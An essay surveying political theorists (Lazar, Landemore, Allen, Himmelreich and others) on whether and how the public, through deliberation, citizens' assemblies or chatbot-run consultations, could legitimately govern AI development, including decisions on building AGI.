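# Political theorists on whether deliberative democracy can or should govern AI

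## What it would mean for the public to govern AI

Democratic governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means that the people who live with the technology's effects govern it. Political theorists disagree about whether the public has a right to decide if, how fast and for what purposes companies build advanced AI. They also disagree about whether ordinary people could do so well. Most proposals for public decision-making draw on deliberative democracy, the view that collective decisions gain legitimacy from free and equal people exchanging reasons, not just from counting votes.

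A few governments and a handful of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, now make most of these decisions. In January 2026 one of these companies, Anthropic, published a new "constitution" for its model Claude. A small team at the company wrote it, with input from some outside experts and from Claude itself. In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore objects that Anthropic did not consult the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude.

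### Deliberation, sortition and legitimacy

Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberation as communication in which people weigh and reflect on their preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern. They keep the definition neutral so that "bad deliberation" is not a contradiction. They contrast deliberative democracy with aggregative democracy, which is based on counting votes, but in practice most democracies need both. People talk first, then vote if they still disagree. By then they should understand the issue and each other's interests better, and know more precisely what they disagree about.

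According to *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. Saying that the majority favours a policy is not enough. Early theorists such as Jürgen Habermas also stressed rational argument and hoped for consensus. According to Bächtiger and colleagues, later theorists accepted personal testimony and storytelling as well, partly because formal argument comes more easily to people with more schooling. They also came to accept a fair compromise as a good result where values conflict. On the later view, a warehouse worker's account of taking orders from software would count as a contribution to a debate on AI, even if the worker offered no general principle.

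Millions of people cannot hold one conversation, so the usual answer is sortition, which means choosing people for a public role by random selection, usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population. A citizens' assembly, which theorists also call a mini-public, is a group of ordinary people chosen this way who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations or decisions. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collected close to 300 examples of assemblies, juries and panels of this general kind. It judged them well suited to dilemmas about values, problems that involve trade-offs and long-term issues, and advised that members meet in person for at least four full days.

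Ireland's assembly on abortion is a convenient example because it led to a clear decision. The Irish constitution then prohibited abortion in a clause called the Eighth Amendment. Organisers chose 99 citizens at random to reflect the population broadly. According to the Council of Europe, the members heard and questioned legal and medical experts over five weekends between October 2016 and April 2017. A parliamentary committee studied their advisory report and in December 2017 recommended a referendum on removing the clause. The electorate made the final decision on 25 May 2018, voting to remove it by 66.4 per cent to 33.6 per cent.

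Random selection for a citizens' assembly still depends partly on who volunteers. According to the official Irish Citizens' Assembly website, organisers using the more recent method write to a random set of households, each of which may put forward one adult, and then hold a second draw among the applicants to match the group to the population. The 2023 assembly on drug use met its census targets for age and region exactly. But people who ignore the letter never enter the second draw, so an assembly can match the country on age and region while over-representing people willing to give up their weekends.

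Deliberation is supposed to confer legitimacy, the standing that makes it permissible for some people to exercise power over others. Legitimacy depends on who uses power and how, as well as on the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates this normative sense from a descriptive one, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber and concerns only what people believe about their rulers. An AI company that the public widely trusts could be legitimate in Weber's sense and still have no right to its power.

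Philosophers disagree about where that right comes from. Instrumentalists consider only outcomes, so if a board of experts made better decisions than a democracy, they would say legitimacy doesn't require democracy. Pure proceduralists hold that a fair democratic procedure makes a decision legitimate whatever its content. Many others want both a fair procedure and a tolerable result. Deliberative democrats think legitimacy depends at least partly on public discussion, so they care how a decision about AI is made, even when the decision is a good one.

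### Four decisions

"Governing AI" can refer to at least four decisions, and an argument for public control of one may fail for another.

- **Whether to build a system at all.** The obvious candidate is AGI, or artificial general intelligence: roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks, though authors' definitions differ. A public with power over this decision could refuse.
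- **How fast to proceed.** This includes the pace of development and the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release.
- **Which values a system follows.** Someone has to settle what a model will help with, what it will refuse and how it handles questions on which cultures disagree.
- **Where people may use it.** Examples are limits on relationships between people and AI companions, and rules on whether AI agents may replace human workers.

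The companies largely control how AI is built, how fast it develops and what values it has. Power over its use is spread more widely, among employers, schools, public agencies and individuals.

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that the moral case for letting the public make a decision is stronger when it harms or benefits third parties, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. Most choices about one's own use of AI don't meet these conditions, and Ovadya and colleagues would leave them to individuals. A person who dislikes one chatbot's tone can try another, though switching is harder when the chatbot is built into a phone. Nobody can opt out of a labour market that AI agents have transformed, so the case for public decision is stronger for whether to build a system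 that could transform it than for a chatbot's tone.

The companies' own experiments have mostly asked the public about AI's values and conduct rather than the pace of its development. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans which principles a model should follow. Meta held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, and Landemore reports that their topics included chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivities and data retention. Evidence that people answer such questions sensibly is only indirect evidence that they could set the pace of development, which requires different information and has different consequences if they get it wrong.

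### Three degrees of public power

The weakest degree of public power is consultation, in which those in charge ask for views and then do as they think best. When a company chooses the questions and may ignore the answers, the result is democratic input. Ovadya and colleagues, who grade public power on a scale from zero to five, put Anthropic's 2023 exercise at level one. The company removed duplicates from the public's principles, reworded some and trained a research model on them. It later used one clause in training a model it released. Participants had no say in which clauses the company kept.

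In the next arrangement, the authority must answer the public's recommendations but need not accept them. The Irish government and parliament, for example, commit in advance to a detailed public response to what an assembly proposes. Ovadya and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement at their level two, where the public process produces a finished rule that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand. An Irish assembly's recommendation, by contrast, remains only a report if the government and parliament do nothing.

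At the highest degree, the public's decision is binding. In the interview *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore gave Claudia Chwalisz an American example. A commission of 13 ordinary voters (four Republicans, four Democrats and five independents) drew Michigan's new electoral maps, which became law. But even binding power can be narrow if someone else chooses the question, so the upper levels of Ovadya and colleagues' scale add powers over the agenda. At level four, a binding process starts automatically when some condition arises, such as a company's plan to deploy a new model. At level five, public bodies also decide when and how such processes take place. Democratic control in the full sense means that the public has the power to set the agenda and make decisions that companies must follow.

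How much power a body has is separate from how well it represents the public. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about whether individual posts should stay up, but Meta did not design it to represent users. Meta's forums on AI were meant to be representative, but they could only advise the company.

A government's promise to act on an assembly's proposals is also weaker than it looks. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, had 150 members drawn by lot. It described its task as producing proposals that would go "without filter" to a referendum, a parliamentary vote or direct regulation, and it approved 149. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that the authorities had implemented 20 per cent of the recommendations, and another 51 per cent in modified form. That is a considerable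 influence on policy, and more than critics had assumed, but the authorities still changed just over half the recommendations despite the promise not to filter them. Landemore told Democracy Technologies, an online publication, that the constitution did not allow President Emmanuel Macron to make that promise.

A company that pledges to follow an assembly's decision can still disregard it if it is free to withdraw the pledge. Binding public authority does not depend on the company's goodwill, because it is the legal power of a public body to permit, set conditions on or forbid AI development, with penalties for disobedience.

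### Whether the public can decide, and whether it should

Writers disagree about whether the public *can* govern AI and whether it *should*, and they often blur the two questions. The first depends on whether people would understand the choices, decide quickly enough to keep up with events, take part in large enough numbers for a global technology, and be able to make companies comply. The second is about who has the right to decide.

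According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers David Estlund and Cristina Lafont object that theories which give power to those who know best confuse expertise with political authority. Similarly, a doctor may know better than a patient which operation is best, but still needs the patient's consent. Joseph Raz replied that the objection shows only that knowledge is not enough for authority, and that it may still be necessary. If Raz is right, evidence about the public's competence is relevant to its right to decide but does not establish that right.

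The objection also applies to some defences of democracy. Landemore has argued that a group with diverse perspectives can outperform a less diverse group of experts. Lafont answers that if democracy's value lay in finding correct answers, citizens would have to defer once somebody had found them. Lafont holds that people deserve a justification for the rules they live under because they are equals, whether or not they improve the answer.

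Some philosophers, thinking of climate change and pandemics, ask whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence for what to do is solid and the democratic process is failing to act. Anyone who wanted to leave AI to experts on these grounds would have to show that all three conditions hold. Solid evidence for what to do looks like the hardest condition to meet.

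France's convention on the end of life shows that ordinary people can do competent work without settling whether they have the right to decide. Its 185 members, chosen by lot, held nine meetings and recommended that France legalise assisted suicide and euthanasia under conditions. The government then drafted a bill on assisted dying that departed from their recommendations on access for minors and avoided the words "assisted suicide", but Macron called the members back to explain where the bill followed their recommendations and where it stopped short. The members had evidently produced something that a government could use. Yet when one of them asked why the convention had less power than its predecessor on climate, the president of the National Assembly answered, in Landemore's recollection, "you have no legitimacy to decide."

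Even if parliament had granted members full authority on the first day, they would still have lacked the ability to govern themselves. A former member later wrote that they never learned to do so because they had so little control over the agenda and the choice of experts. When they were offered the chance to write their own report, they left it to the facilitators because they did not trust one another. Landemore takes the testimony as a reason to give members more control from the start, but a sceptic could as easily take it as a reason for caution.

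The National Assembly gave an assisted-dying bill final approval on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*France gives final approval to assisted-dying bill*). A constitutional review was still to come. It is hard to say how much the convention contributed, because more than 80 per cent of the French already supported assisted dying in polls when it met.

### The theorists and the steps of the argument

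Landemore is a professor of political science at Yale and a fellow at the Institute for Ethics in AI in Oxford. She argues that ordinary people chosen by lot can govern, and she sat on the committee that ran the end-of-life convention, so she writes about assemblies as an organiser and advocate as well as a scholar. In October 2026, she discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* why elected officials, technical experts and AI companies should not settle the purpose and limits of AI by themselves.

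Danielle Allen is James Bryant Conant University Professor at Harvard and directs its Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation. In her theory of power-sharing liberalism, a just society must protect people's equal share in political power as firmly as their private freedoms. She wants governments to steer technology towards human flourishing as well as punish harm.

Seth Lazar is a philosopher and a professor at Johns Hopkins University's School of Government and Policy and at the Australian National University. He founded and directs the MINT Lab, which studies how liberal democratic institutions might survive the spread of powerful AI. In his work on AI companies, he asks what could make their power over other people legitimate.

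Allen and Lazar both belong to GETTING-Plurality (Governance of Emerging Technology and Tech Innovations for Next-Gen Governance), a research network of philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists, lawyers and technologists that Allen leads from her lab at Harvard. The membership list on the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation's *Technology & Democracy* page includes Aviv Ovadya, two of his co-authors on the scale of public power, several people from Microsoft and one from Meta, but not Landemore. Allen and Lazar also commented on drafts of Ovadya's paper. Agreement among members of this network is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never worked together.

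The case for public government of AI depends on three steps, and Lazar, Landemore and Allen each have most to offer on one of them. The first is to settle whether companies need the public's authorisation before they build systems that will have power over everyone, and Lazar's account of legitimacy bears directly on that question. If they do, the public needs a way to form a judgement, and Landemore's assemblies are a proposal for how that deliberation could work. The third step, central to Allen's programme, is enforcement, which is needed because companies have to obey the public's judgement even when they disagree with it.

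## Whether AI companies' power is legitimate: Seth Lazar's argument

Seth Lazar argues that an AI company can make a useful product and obey the law but still lack the right to the power the product gives it. AI gives some people new power over others, and in his view good results alone do not justify that power. Its holders must also follow proper procedures in using it and have a right to hold it. In a democracy, that right comes from the people subject to the power, who must be able to check that its holders meet both requirements.

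### How AI gives companies power

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. A lender's credit-scoring model affects an applicant's prospects, and a search engine affects what its users believe. AI increases such power because it lets fewer people have bigger effects on a wider range of choices in more people's lives. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a secret algorithm that informs American decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. No individual could once influence bail decisions across several jurisdictions except through the proper legislative and judicial processes. The chief executive of Northpointe, which owns COMPAS, can now do so by telling engineers to change its definition of fairness.

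In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that social media, search engines and chatbots have a further kind of power. He calls them algorithmic intermediaries because people increasingly deal with one another through them. Laws and languages also shape how people deal with one another, but they change slowly and no single person controls them. A human go-between, such as a broker, can adapt to each client but has few clients. An algorithmic intermediary reaches as many people as a law does and adapts to each of them as a broker would. One executive can also change it for billions of people, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he changed Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts.

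Lazar thinks power can do good, such as protecting the weak from the strong, but needs justification because it conflicts with three democratic values. It threatens the liberty of the people subject to it, who risk wrongful interference. It also undermines equality by placing them below the power-holder in a hierarchy, and a society with such a hierarchy is not fully governing itself.

### Purpose, procedure and authority

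Lazar judges power by what it is for, how its holders use it and who they are. The first test, which he calls substantive justification, is whether the power serves a worthwhile aim. The second is procedural legitimacy, which is narrower than legitimacy in the usual sense. Power-holders must have no more power than their aim requires. They must apply rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let people see and answer the evidence against them. People must also be able to challenge power-holders' decisions and ultimately replace the power-holders.

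The third test, proper authority, is whether the particular people who hold power have a right to it. In Lazar's account, they do if the people subject to that power have authorised them, typically through democratic processes. Authorisation restores equality because those who hold power then depend on those subject to it.

Good results cannot satisfy the tests of procedure and authority, just as a doctor's better judgement cannot replace a patient's consent. Lazar says people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, simply because he is a dictator.

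Lazar allows one exception. Acting without authority is permissible when the authorised decision-makers are set on a gravely wrong course, the stakes are high enough, and there is no other way to do right. An AI company might appeal to this exception by arguing that it must build AGI before a more reckless rival does. But it would have to show that no authorised route was open, which is difficult for a company that has never asked for authorisation.

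### The publicity requirement

Lazar derives the publicity requirement from procedure and authority. Members of a community must be able to determine whether power over them is exercised legitimately and with proper authority. This follows fairly directly from procedure, since people can't hold the powerful to rules without knowing whether they follow them. Lazar also makes the stronger claim that if a company treats everyone fairly but in complete secrecy, its users are still not its equals, because being equals partly consists in being able to tell that you are.

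Lazar bases the link with authority on a comparison with consent. Consent counts for little if people do not know what they are agreeing to, and they cannot withdraw it if they do not know whether it is still in force. Lazar imagines a town that deputises 1,000 litter constables through a secret computer lottery and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The town has tried to give the stranger authority, but nobody can verify this, so the passer-by has no reason to obey.

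Lazar argues that companies owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to each person affected. They need not explain every decision, but they must be able to explain to a reasonably competent citizen how their systems make decisions. If publishing an explanation would let people game a system, the company can give it to the public's representatives instead.

Some critics reply that accuracy matters more than explanation, since a patient would choose a treatment that no one can explain over one that is understood but works less well. Lazar answers that doctors can test treatments in trials, and that their interests mostly match their patients'. Neither is usually true of companies that use AI to predict and shape behaviour.

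### What a chatbot refuses to answer

Suppose a company decides that its chatbot, which hundreds of millions of people use, will no longer answer questions about doses of common medicines. The company is exercising power in Lazar's sense, because it removes an option from users who have no comparable control over it. Lazar argues that efforts to "align" chatbots with human values are largely exercises of this kind of power over users, although people usually describe them as ways of governing the model.

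To pass the test of purpose, the company would have to show that the change prevents enough poisonings to outweigh the harm to, for example, a parent who gets no answer about a feverish child at night. To pass the test of procedure, it would have to announce the rule in advance, keep it narrow, give a nurse the same answer in Spanish as in English, and offer some way to appeal.

The way companies train models makes consistency hard to guarantee. In the method Lazar describes, one copy of a model writes two answers to each of many prompts. Another copy ranks the answers against written principles, and the company uses the rankings to train the model further. Anthropic's first list of principles for Claude drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and it did not rank the principles by priority. The model therefore did much of the interpreting, and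 Lazar concludes that it exercised power over users alongside the company. If he is right, publishing the principles is not enough to tell people what the model will refuse. The company would also have to test whether the model treats like cases alike and publish the results.

Even if the rule were sensible and consistent, the company might have no authority to make it. Lazar distinguishes three kinds of authorised power. Public bodies act in the people's name. Private companies act on the people's behalf when they do governing work that a public body could have done, and otherwise by the people's leave, as ordinary businesses do. A company acting on the people's behalf must meet much the same standards as a public agency. One acting by their leave must still be able to show that it is authorised, but the procedural standards may not apply to it.

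The rule looks like governing if the chatbot has become a main source of medical advice, but if it is one product among many, the company can say that it is only running a business. Lazar does not draw a sharp line between governing and running a business, so companies can argue that they are only doing the latter.

### A greenlight for AGI

Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, apply similar concerns to the decision to build AGI. (The cover is dated March 2023, but they write about 2023 in the past tense, so the text must be from early 2024.) Alex Pascal had worked on AI and democracy policy in the Biden White House. He and Lazar object that the public debate has been about guardrails, which limit the harm AI does as companies develop it. They consider guardrails necessary but want a democratic "greenlight" first, meaning a public decision on whether to build AGI at all.

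They cite human cloning as proof that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose to. But cloning a person promised little profit or military advantage, so it was much easier to stop than AGI would be. Governments that banned it also did so through ordinary legislation, so the precedent does not show that any new democratic process is needed.

Even if the public chose AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want the public to control its development. They welcome companies' experiments with democratic input, but point out that a company accepting input also controls the agenda and decides where input is welcome. The public interest will sometimes conflict with investors' returns, for example over which data to train on. When investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, Lazar and Pascal expect the investors' interests to prevail, whatever the company's formal structure. They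 cite the crisis at OpenAI in late 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive and he returned within days.

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) supports the distinction between input and control. Cohen and Suzor report that technology companies tend to consult the public on narrow matters, such as a user interface or a single policy, and keep the right to judge whether the public's recommendations are feasible. Lazar and Pascal's remedy includes deep democratic oversight and a "public option", a publicly funded AI programme driven only by the public interest. They thought the American government's National AI Research Resource could lead towards one, but only with at least ten times the commitment.

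They also argue that AGI could end democracy even if it were safe in the usual sense and never rebelled. A system that is better than people at most cognitive tasks would probably be better at governing too. Clubs, schools and government agencies would be tempted to let it enforce their rules, then write them, and finally choose their priorities. Making AGI controllable would not be enough, because experience with automation suggests that people stop paying attention when they supervise a reliable machine. This prediction about human behaviour could be wrong, but technical safety research would not remove the danger it describes.

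According to Lazar and Pascal, the people building the most advanced systems expected AGI in two to five years, which meant between early 2026 and early 2029. The forecast looks reasonable so far. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, a 2026 set of slides about his lab's work, Lazar judged AGI "very close" if defined by what systems can do, since the best models could already do a significant proportion of computer-based work. Approving AGI now would therefore mean letting companies finish something they have largely built. In the same slides, Lazar calls "ought we build it at all?" an obvious but under-examined question, though less under-examined since a public backlash began. He also worries that governments may centralise too much authority in trying to make AI safe.

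### From affecting everyone to needing everyone's permission

Lazar and Pascal argue that because AGI will profoundly affect everyone, it is "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few companies to pursue it on their own. This isn't self-evident, since shipping containers changed the lives of people who had never seen one, and few would say their inventor needed the electorate's permission. Lazar himself accepts that some choices, such as personal decisions about relationships, belong to the chooser alone even when they deeply affect others.

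Lazar's theory of power supports a better premise, that authorisation is necessary for one-way control but not for every large effect. The inventor of the shipping container transformed ports but could not keep directing them, whereas a company whose AGI did much of a country's work could keep changing what the system did and for whom. The company might reply that it has no power over anyone until it releases the system. But Lazar defines power as an ability, so a company could have it before using it. This response to the company works for a finished system but is less convincing for the early research that leads to one.

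It is also unclear who "everyone" is. For Lazar, authorisation comes from the political community in which the power is exercised, but AGI's effects would cross borders. If Americans voted for AGI, Kenyans would still not have authorised it. Some democratic theorists would give a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, which here would require a worldwide vote. Others would give a say only to those whom the decision binds, which might exclude most foreigners. Lazar and Pascal write of "democratic publics" in the plural, but do not say what should happen if those publics disagree.

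Refusing to build AGI would also affect everyone, including patients who might have benefited from its discoveries. The size of the effects is therefore a reason to let the public decide, but not a reason to treat the public's silence as a no. Requiring a public greenlight treats silence that way, so it needs a further argument, perhaps that building AGI is harder to reverse than waiting.

### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

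Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from its design to its deployment. He has five objections:

- The call rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a demand for legitimation.
- It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing governance structures.
- Participation takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
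- It is morally myopic, creating popular oversights and moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong kind of response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that prompt the call.

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. He accepts that AI should be democratised and asks how to do it.

Lazar has a good answer to Himmelreich's claim about legitimation. As *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) describes it, Himmelreich argues that organisations use AI within systems that are already coercive, and that AI does not make the coercion more pervasive. But a chatbot that removes an option exercises power without coercing anyone. Stone and Mittelstadt add that a new relationship of power needs its own legitimation, even if the amount of coercion stays the same. COMPAS, for example, gave a private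 company influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt thank Lazar for his comments and presented the paper at his lab, so their support is not independent.

Lazar argues that people are entitled to public authorisation as equals, not that it would make AI fairer, so the complaint about injustice mostly doesn't apply to his argument. Wielinga and Buijsman, in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, likewise prefer arguments about people's relations to one another to arguments about outcomes.

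The objections about burden and redundancy are harder to dismiss. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) also objects that participation burdens citizens, and recommends indirect democratic oversight. Lazar can accept indirect oversight, since he and Pascal say that people may govern through representatives. But then an elected legislature could give the greenlight, which brings his position close to Himmelreich's. Neither Lazar nor Himmelreich has shown that the public would choose wisely, but Lazar's argument for authority does not depend on it.

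### Consent and the ordinary law

Lazar argues that users' agreement to a company's terms is not enough to make its power legitimate, for two main reasons. First, one person's consent can harm others, as when a company uses data that one user shares to infer things about people who never agreed. Second, consent counts only if refusing is a reasonable alternative, and few people can realistically stop using digital technology altogether. Users could still choose a better-run service, but Lazar thinks it unfair for a careless company to gain legitimacy from a competitor's costly good behaviour. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poorer people tend to have fewer alternatives, and conclude that consent can at best justify systems where little is at stake, which would exclude AGI.

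Companies have a stronger defence in ordinary law. Legislatures let people form companies, sell software and do whatever the law does not forbid, and a legislature that wanted to stop AGI could ban it. Stone and Mittelstadt accept part of this. They assume powers the law has already legitimated need no further approval, so many lenders and employers who use automated systems may already be acting legitimately. They also think legislators can authorise AI without making technical decisions, just as legislators license and regulate insurers without setting each premium.

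Lazar replies that authorisation must be informed and must cover what the company actually does. He gives the example of online copyright enforcement, which governments left to the platforms. The platforms removed more material than the law required because that was the cheapest way to avoid liability. In his view, they were rewriting copyright law without permission. By the same reasoning, a company law passed before anyone could build AGI does not authorise a company to build it. This argument works if the legislature has never considered the matter, but it is much weaker if the legislature has studied frontier AI, regulated it and knowingly left companies free to continue. Lazar would then have to argue that the legislature's decision was not democratic enough.

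Lazar can make that argument, but it has a drawback. Stone and Mittelstadt find that each of the main theories of legitimacy fits automated decisions badly. Consent fails for the reasons above. Another theory, from the philosopher John Rawls, requires justifications that no reasonable person would reject. Rawls meant it for constitutional basics, and it does not clearly settle questions such as how many people a court should detain needlessly to prevent one more crime. They find democratic authorisation the most promising, but it requires equal influence, which no unequal society has. They conclude that a flawed process gives some legitimacy, in proportion to how equal it is. Lazar also treats legitimacy and authority as matters of degree, but neither he nor Stone and Mittelstadt say how much would be enough for AGI.

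### Starting from the governed

Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, agrees with Lazar that designing these systems is a form of governing, but thinks he is wrong to start with who has the right to rule. Jørgensen would first ask what rights the governed have, as feminist philosophers such as Susan Okin and Iris Marion Young did. Their approach also reveals injustices that nobody in particular commits, which arise when the uncoordinated choices of many people leave one group with fewer options. Lazar's argument about authority hardly applies to these injustices, because there is no ruler whose authority one could challenge.

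Jørgensen also doubts that algorithmic power is as new as Lazar suggests. The law can also remove an option without threatening anyone. For example, American women could not get credit in their own names until 1974, because the system did not recognise them as eligible. General abilities such as speech are much harder to remove, online or off. When Chinese censors filtered criticism of the government in 2022, people posted walls of text repeating the words for "good" and "correct", and readers understood the protest. The same probably holds for chatbots, since a company can close an account completely, but users who rephrase a question may well get round a refusal. Lazar could concede all this and keep his main argument, which requires companies' power to be real, whether or not it is new.

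Her point about rights matters more for the greenlight. A majority could authorise a company to build a model that refuses to help an unpopular minority. Lazar's tests of purpose and procedure would rule that out, but a vote in favour of building AGI would not, so the public's permission would have to include limits protecting people who lost the vote.

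## How citizens would deliberate about AI: Hélène Landemore's proposals

The public needs a way to reach a judgement before it can give or refuse permission for AGI. Landemore favours citizens' assemblies, but her August 2026 plan would begin with a faster method, a worldwide consultation that the AI companies would run through their own chatbots.

### Why a random group might reason well

Landemore's case for sortition, or choosing an assembly's members by lot, rests on cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people see a problem and look for solutions. Experts with the same training tend to get stuck at the same point, so adding another helps little. A nurse, a farmer and a bus driver may each know less, but they get stuck at different points, and in discussion one can often carry on where another stopped. Nobody knows in advance which perspective will help with a political question,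 so Landemore would draw members at random. Her 2020 book *Open Democracy* puts such assemblies at the centre of government, with power to set the agenda and make laws.

The argument depends on members recognising a good idea when they hear one. That is harder with AI because it may take years to find out who was right. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) also note in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* that the benefits of cognitive diversity diminish as problems become larger and more complex.

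### Deliberation for millions

Even a good assembly leaves out nearly everyone. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, Landemore estimates that real deliberation breaks down somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people. She traces the difficulty to a disagreement between the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Jürgen Habermas. Cohen's ideal was a society whose members settle its basic terms by reasoning together in public, much as a jury does. Habermas replied that democratic procedures depend on a social background they cannot regulate. He preferred a two-track system in which parliaments, courts and agencies deliberate formally and make decisions, but take their agenda from unorganised discussion in newspapers, associations and cafés. Landemore doubts that such discussion produces a fair agenda, because inequalities of power distort it and some people are never heard.

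In 2019 France tried to organise some of this discussion. After the Yellow Vest protests, President Macron launched a two-month Great National Debate on taxation, public services, the environment and democracy. It included about 10,000 local meetings, 1.9 million contributions to a government website and 21 assemblies of around 100 people chosen by lot. Landemore estimates that about a million people, or 1.5 per cent of the population, took part directly. But retired people, men and Macron's supporters were over-represented at the local meetings, and few of the working-class people who had started the protests came. On the website, people could post opinions but not reply to one another.

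Landemore considers two ways AI could improve on this. The first, Mass Online Deliberation, is an idea of the Russian engineer Cyril Velikanov. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of volunteers would share one virtual space, and algorithms would group their proposals to make them easier to follow. She worries that the volunteers would again be unrepresentative and that most would scroll passively. Her alternative is to hold many assemblies chosen by lot and keep reshuffling their members until they stop hearing new arguments. She suggests 10 to 15 per cent of the population might be enough. In France, that would mean at least 6.7 million people, or 67,000 assemblies of 100.

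AI could make such a scheme more practical by facilitating discussions, translating, checking facts and grouping arguments. In the published version of the chapter, *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, Landemore answers the title's question with "a qualified yes". She does not count it as deliberation when software compiles people's written opinions into a policy platform, because the people have not exchanged any reasons. She thinks the result could at most be a starting point.

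### From a global assembly to the companies' chatbots

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (June 2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang proposed a global assembly on AI that would agree on limits for the technology and a universal bill of rights. Local assemblies would write more specific policies. The United Nations would commission the process, and former assembly members would help run it. In *We need to democratize AI*, written after OpenAI's boardroom crisis that November, Landemore and Tasioulas recommended assemblies as a way to hold AI companies accountable. They thought the board had given way so easily partly because its members lacked legitimacy and had barely explained their decision.

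The 2026 plan keeps the global assembly but puts it last. Landemore would still prefer to begin with in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, but fears that AI is advancing too fast for that. Only the AI companies can reach enough people quickly. OpenAI and Meta each report about a billion monthly users for their chatbots, and Google reports more than 900 million. No government has two-way contact with so many people at once, though a billion users is still only about one in eight people worldwide.

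The first of the plan's three tiers is a consultation by chatbot. The companies' models would ask users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models would combine the answers into a short draft constitution for AI, with separate results for each region so that disagreements stay visible. This resembles the compiling of opinions that Landemore had earlier said could not replace deliberation, and she accepts that the draft would have limited legitimacy.

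The second tier adds the missing exchange of reasons. People around the world would discuss the draft online in real time, with AI facilitators. They would test the recommendations, replace some, and correct the models' justifications. Landemore does not say whether organisers would choose these people by lot.

In the third tier, countries would hold citizens' assemblies, online and in person, with referendums where possible. A global assembly would then use their results to ratify, amend or replace the draft. Governments would fund the national assemblies and the UN would convene the global one, so this tier would involve public institutions independent of the companies, as well as a wider range of people. The final text would have moral weight but no legal force.

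A fair lottery alone would not be enough to make a global assembly representative. Suppose organisers draw 150 people at random from the whole world. A group that forms 1 per cent of humanity, roughly the population of Germany, can expect one or two members, but has about a 22 per cent chance (0.99^150) of getting none. Organisers therefore use stratified selection, which reserves places for certain groups before drawing lots within each one. This works for a few broad characteristics such as region, age and sex, but it cannot guarantee a place to every people of eight million, because there could be a thousand such groups and only 150 seats.

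### What the companies' trials showed

Landemore cites trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as evidence that her plan could work. In Anthropic's 2023 trial, roughly 1,000 Americans wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them, according to the company's paper *Collective Constitutional AI*. The organisers wanted a sample that matched the country by age, gender, income and geography, but they admitted only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI, because others had submitted off-topic statements in pilot runs. Participants did not discuss the statements with one another.

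Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project kept statements that had enough support in both main opinion groups. They left out a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. They therefore reached consensus partly by setting aside a conflict that people most needed to discuss. The organisers also removed proposals they considered technically infeasible.

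Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own principles. The first model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a stereotyping test, and people found the two models equally helpful and harmless. Landemore concludes that public input can make a model better. The lower bias is weak support for that conclusion, since Anthropic describes the difference as small and found no other clear improvement.

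OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications and paid each $100,000 to build ways of consulting the public. Landemore helped to write the call and choose the winners, as she disclosed in *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (2023), an article in F&D, the International Monetary Fund's magazine. One team produced guidelines that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccine information, but every session included a few people who strongly opposed any restriction on what AI could answer. Some teams found that the people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. Many found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, so asking everyone in the same week, as Landemore suggests, could give a misleading result. OpenAI promised to form a team to build public input into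 its models, but Landemore says the programme never came close to using the company's reach.

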